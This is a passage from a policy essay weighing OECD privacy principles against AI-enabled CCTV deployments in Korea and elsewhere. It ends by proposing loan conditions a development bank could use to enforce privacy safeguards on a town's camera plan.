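Padden's argument is stronger when applied to the OECD's own examples. The OECD's *AI in Government* lists Korean cameras that detect loitering and fighting as a practical example. It says that the cameras anonymise sensitive data, and it calls for public engagement and strong oversight, but it does not discuss whether less intrusive measures would have worked. The OECD's *Prevention of Stalking Crimes Powered by Smart CCTV Video Analysis Technology* presents a Korean project that looks for early signs of stalking and warns both the potential victim and the police. The aim is serious and the benefit could be real, but the software would have to analyse many people who are only waiting for someone.

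APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital-rights organisations, give a less favourable account of the same country. They say that police are developing intelligent cameras, crime prediction and real-time behaviour analysis, and that public bodies lack clear guidelines on AI. They call for human rights impact assessments and a public register of systems. Both are campaigning organisations, but the OECD's short summary leaves out the fact that these questions were open.

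The OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety* (2026) is weaker evidence for Padden, because software wrote the entry and the OECD says it does not represent its official view. The entry reports that Seoul is spending 27.1 billion won to upgrade its cameras and that false alarms have fallen significantly, but it gives no rate. A city considering a similar upgrade should ask for that rate first.

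On this evidence, Padden is right about the OECD's tone and its choice of examples, and the change matters because officials copy examples more readily than principles. But the Guidelines were already loose before that change. They never required anyone to justify a camera, so they were as compatible with the suspicion of surveillance in the 1970s as they are with today's enthusiasm for it.

### What unenforced principles achieve

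All 31 countries that answered the OECD's questionnaire for its 2021 report, 28 of them members, had privacy legislation and either had an enforcement authority or were setting one up. This is weaker evidence of wide adoption than it seems, because 16 of the 28 members applied the GDPR when the OECD sent out the questionnaire in 2019 and so needed such a law anyway. The United States also counted as having privacy legislation, although it had no general federal privacy law. No country outside the OECD had formally adhered to the Guidelines, despite an open invitation.

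The influence of the principles is easier to see where lawmakers have written them into law. Hong Kong's privacy law draws on the OECD principles. Camera operators there answer to a privacy regulator, the PCPD, which has used the law as the basis for detailed advice to them. Its *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* covers cameras that watch for people throwing objects from heights, and AI functions such as face and number-plate recognition.

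Cities often neglect privacy duties they recognise. ITS International's *Report exposes smart city tech gaps* summarises a World Economic Forum study in which eight out of ten cities acknowledged legal obligations on privacy, but fewer than a quarter carried out privacy impact assessments when they introduced new technology. Voluntary principles alone are unlikely to lead to better compliance.

They can still do practical work in a contract. Suppose a development bank finances the first plan, with its 12 cameras, in a town outside Europe. The bank could cite the OECD principles and add terms where they are loose, paying the last third of the loan only after the town:

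- publishes the incidents in each camera's view, and what it tried before filming
- sets the recorder to erase footage after a stated number of hours, and shows an auditor the oldest file
- hands over a risk assessment that it finished before signing the purchase contract
- agrees to a yearly check of the access log against the written purpose

The bank can enforce the first three terms by withholding money, even where no supervisory authority exists. Its leverage ends with the last payment, so it should hold back a smaller sum for each yearly check.
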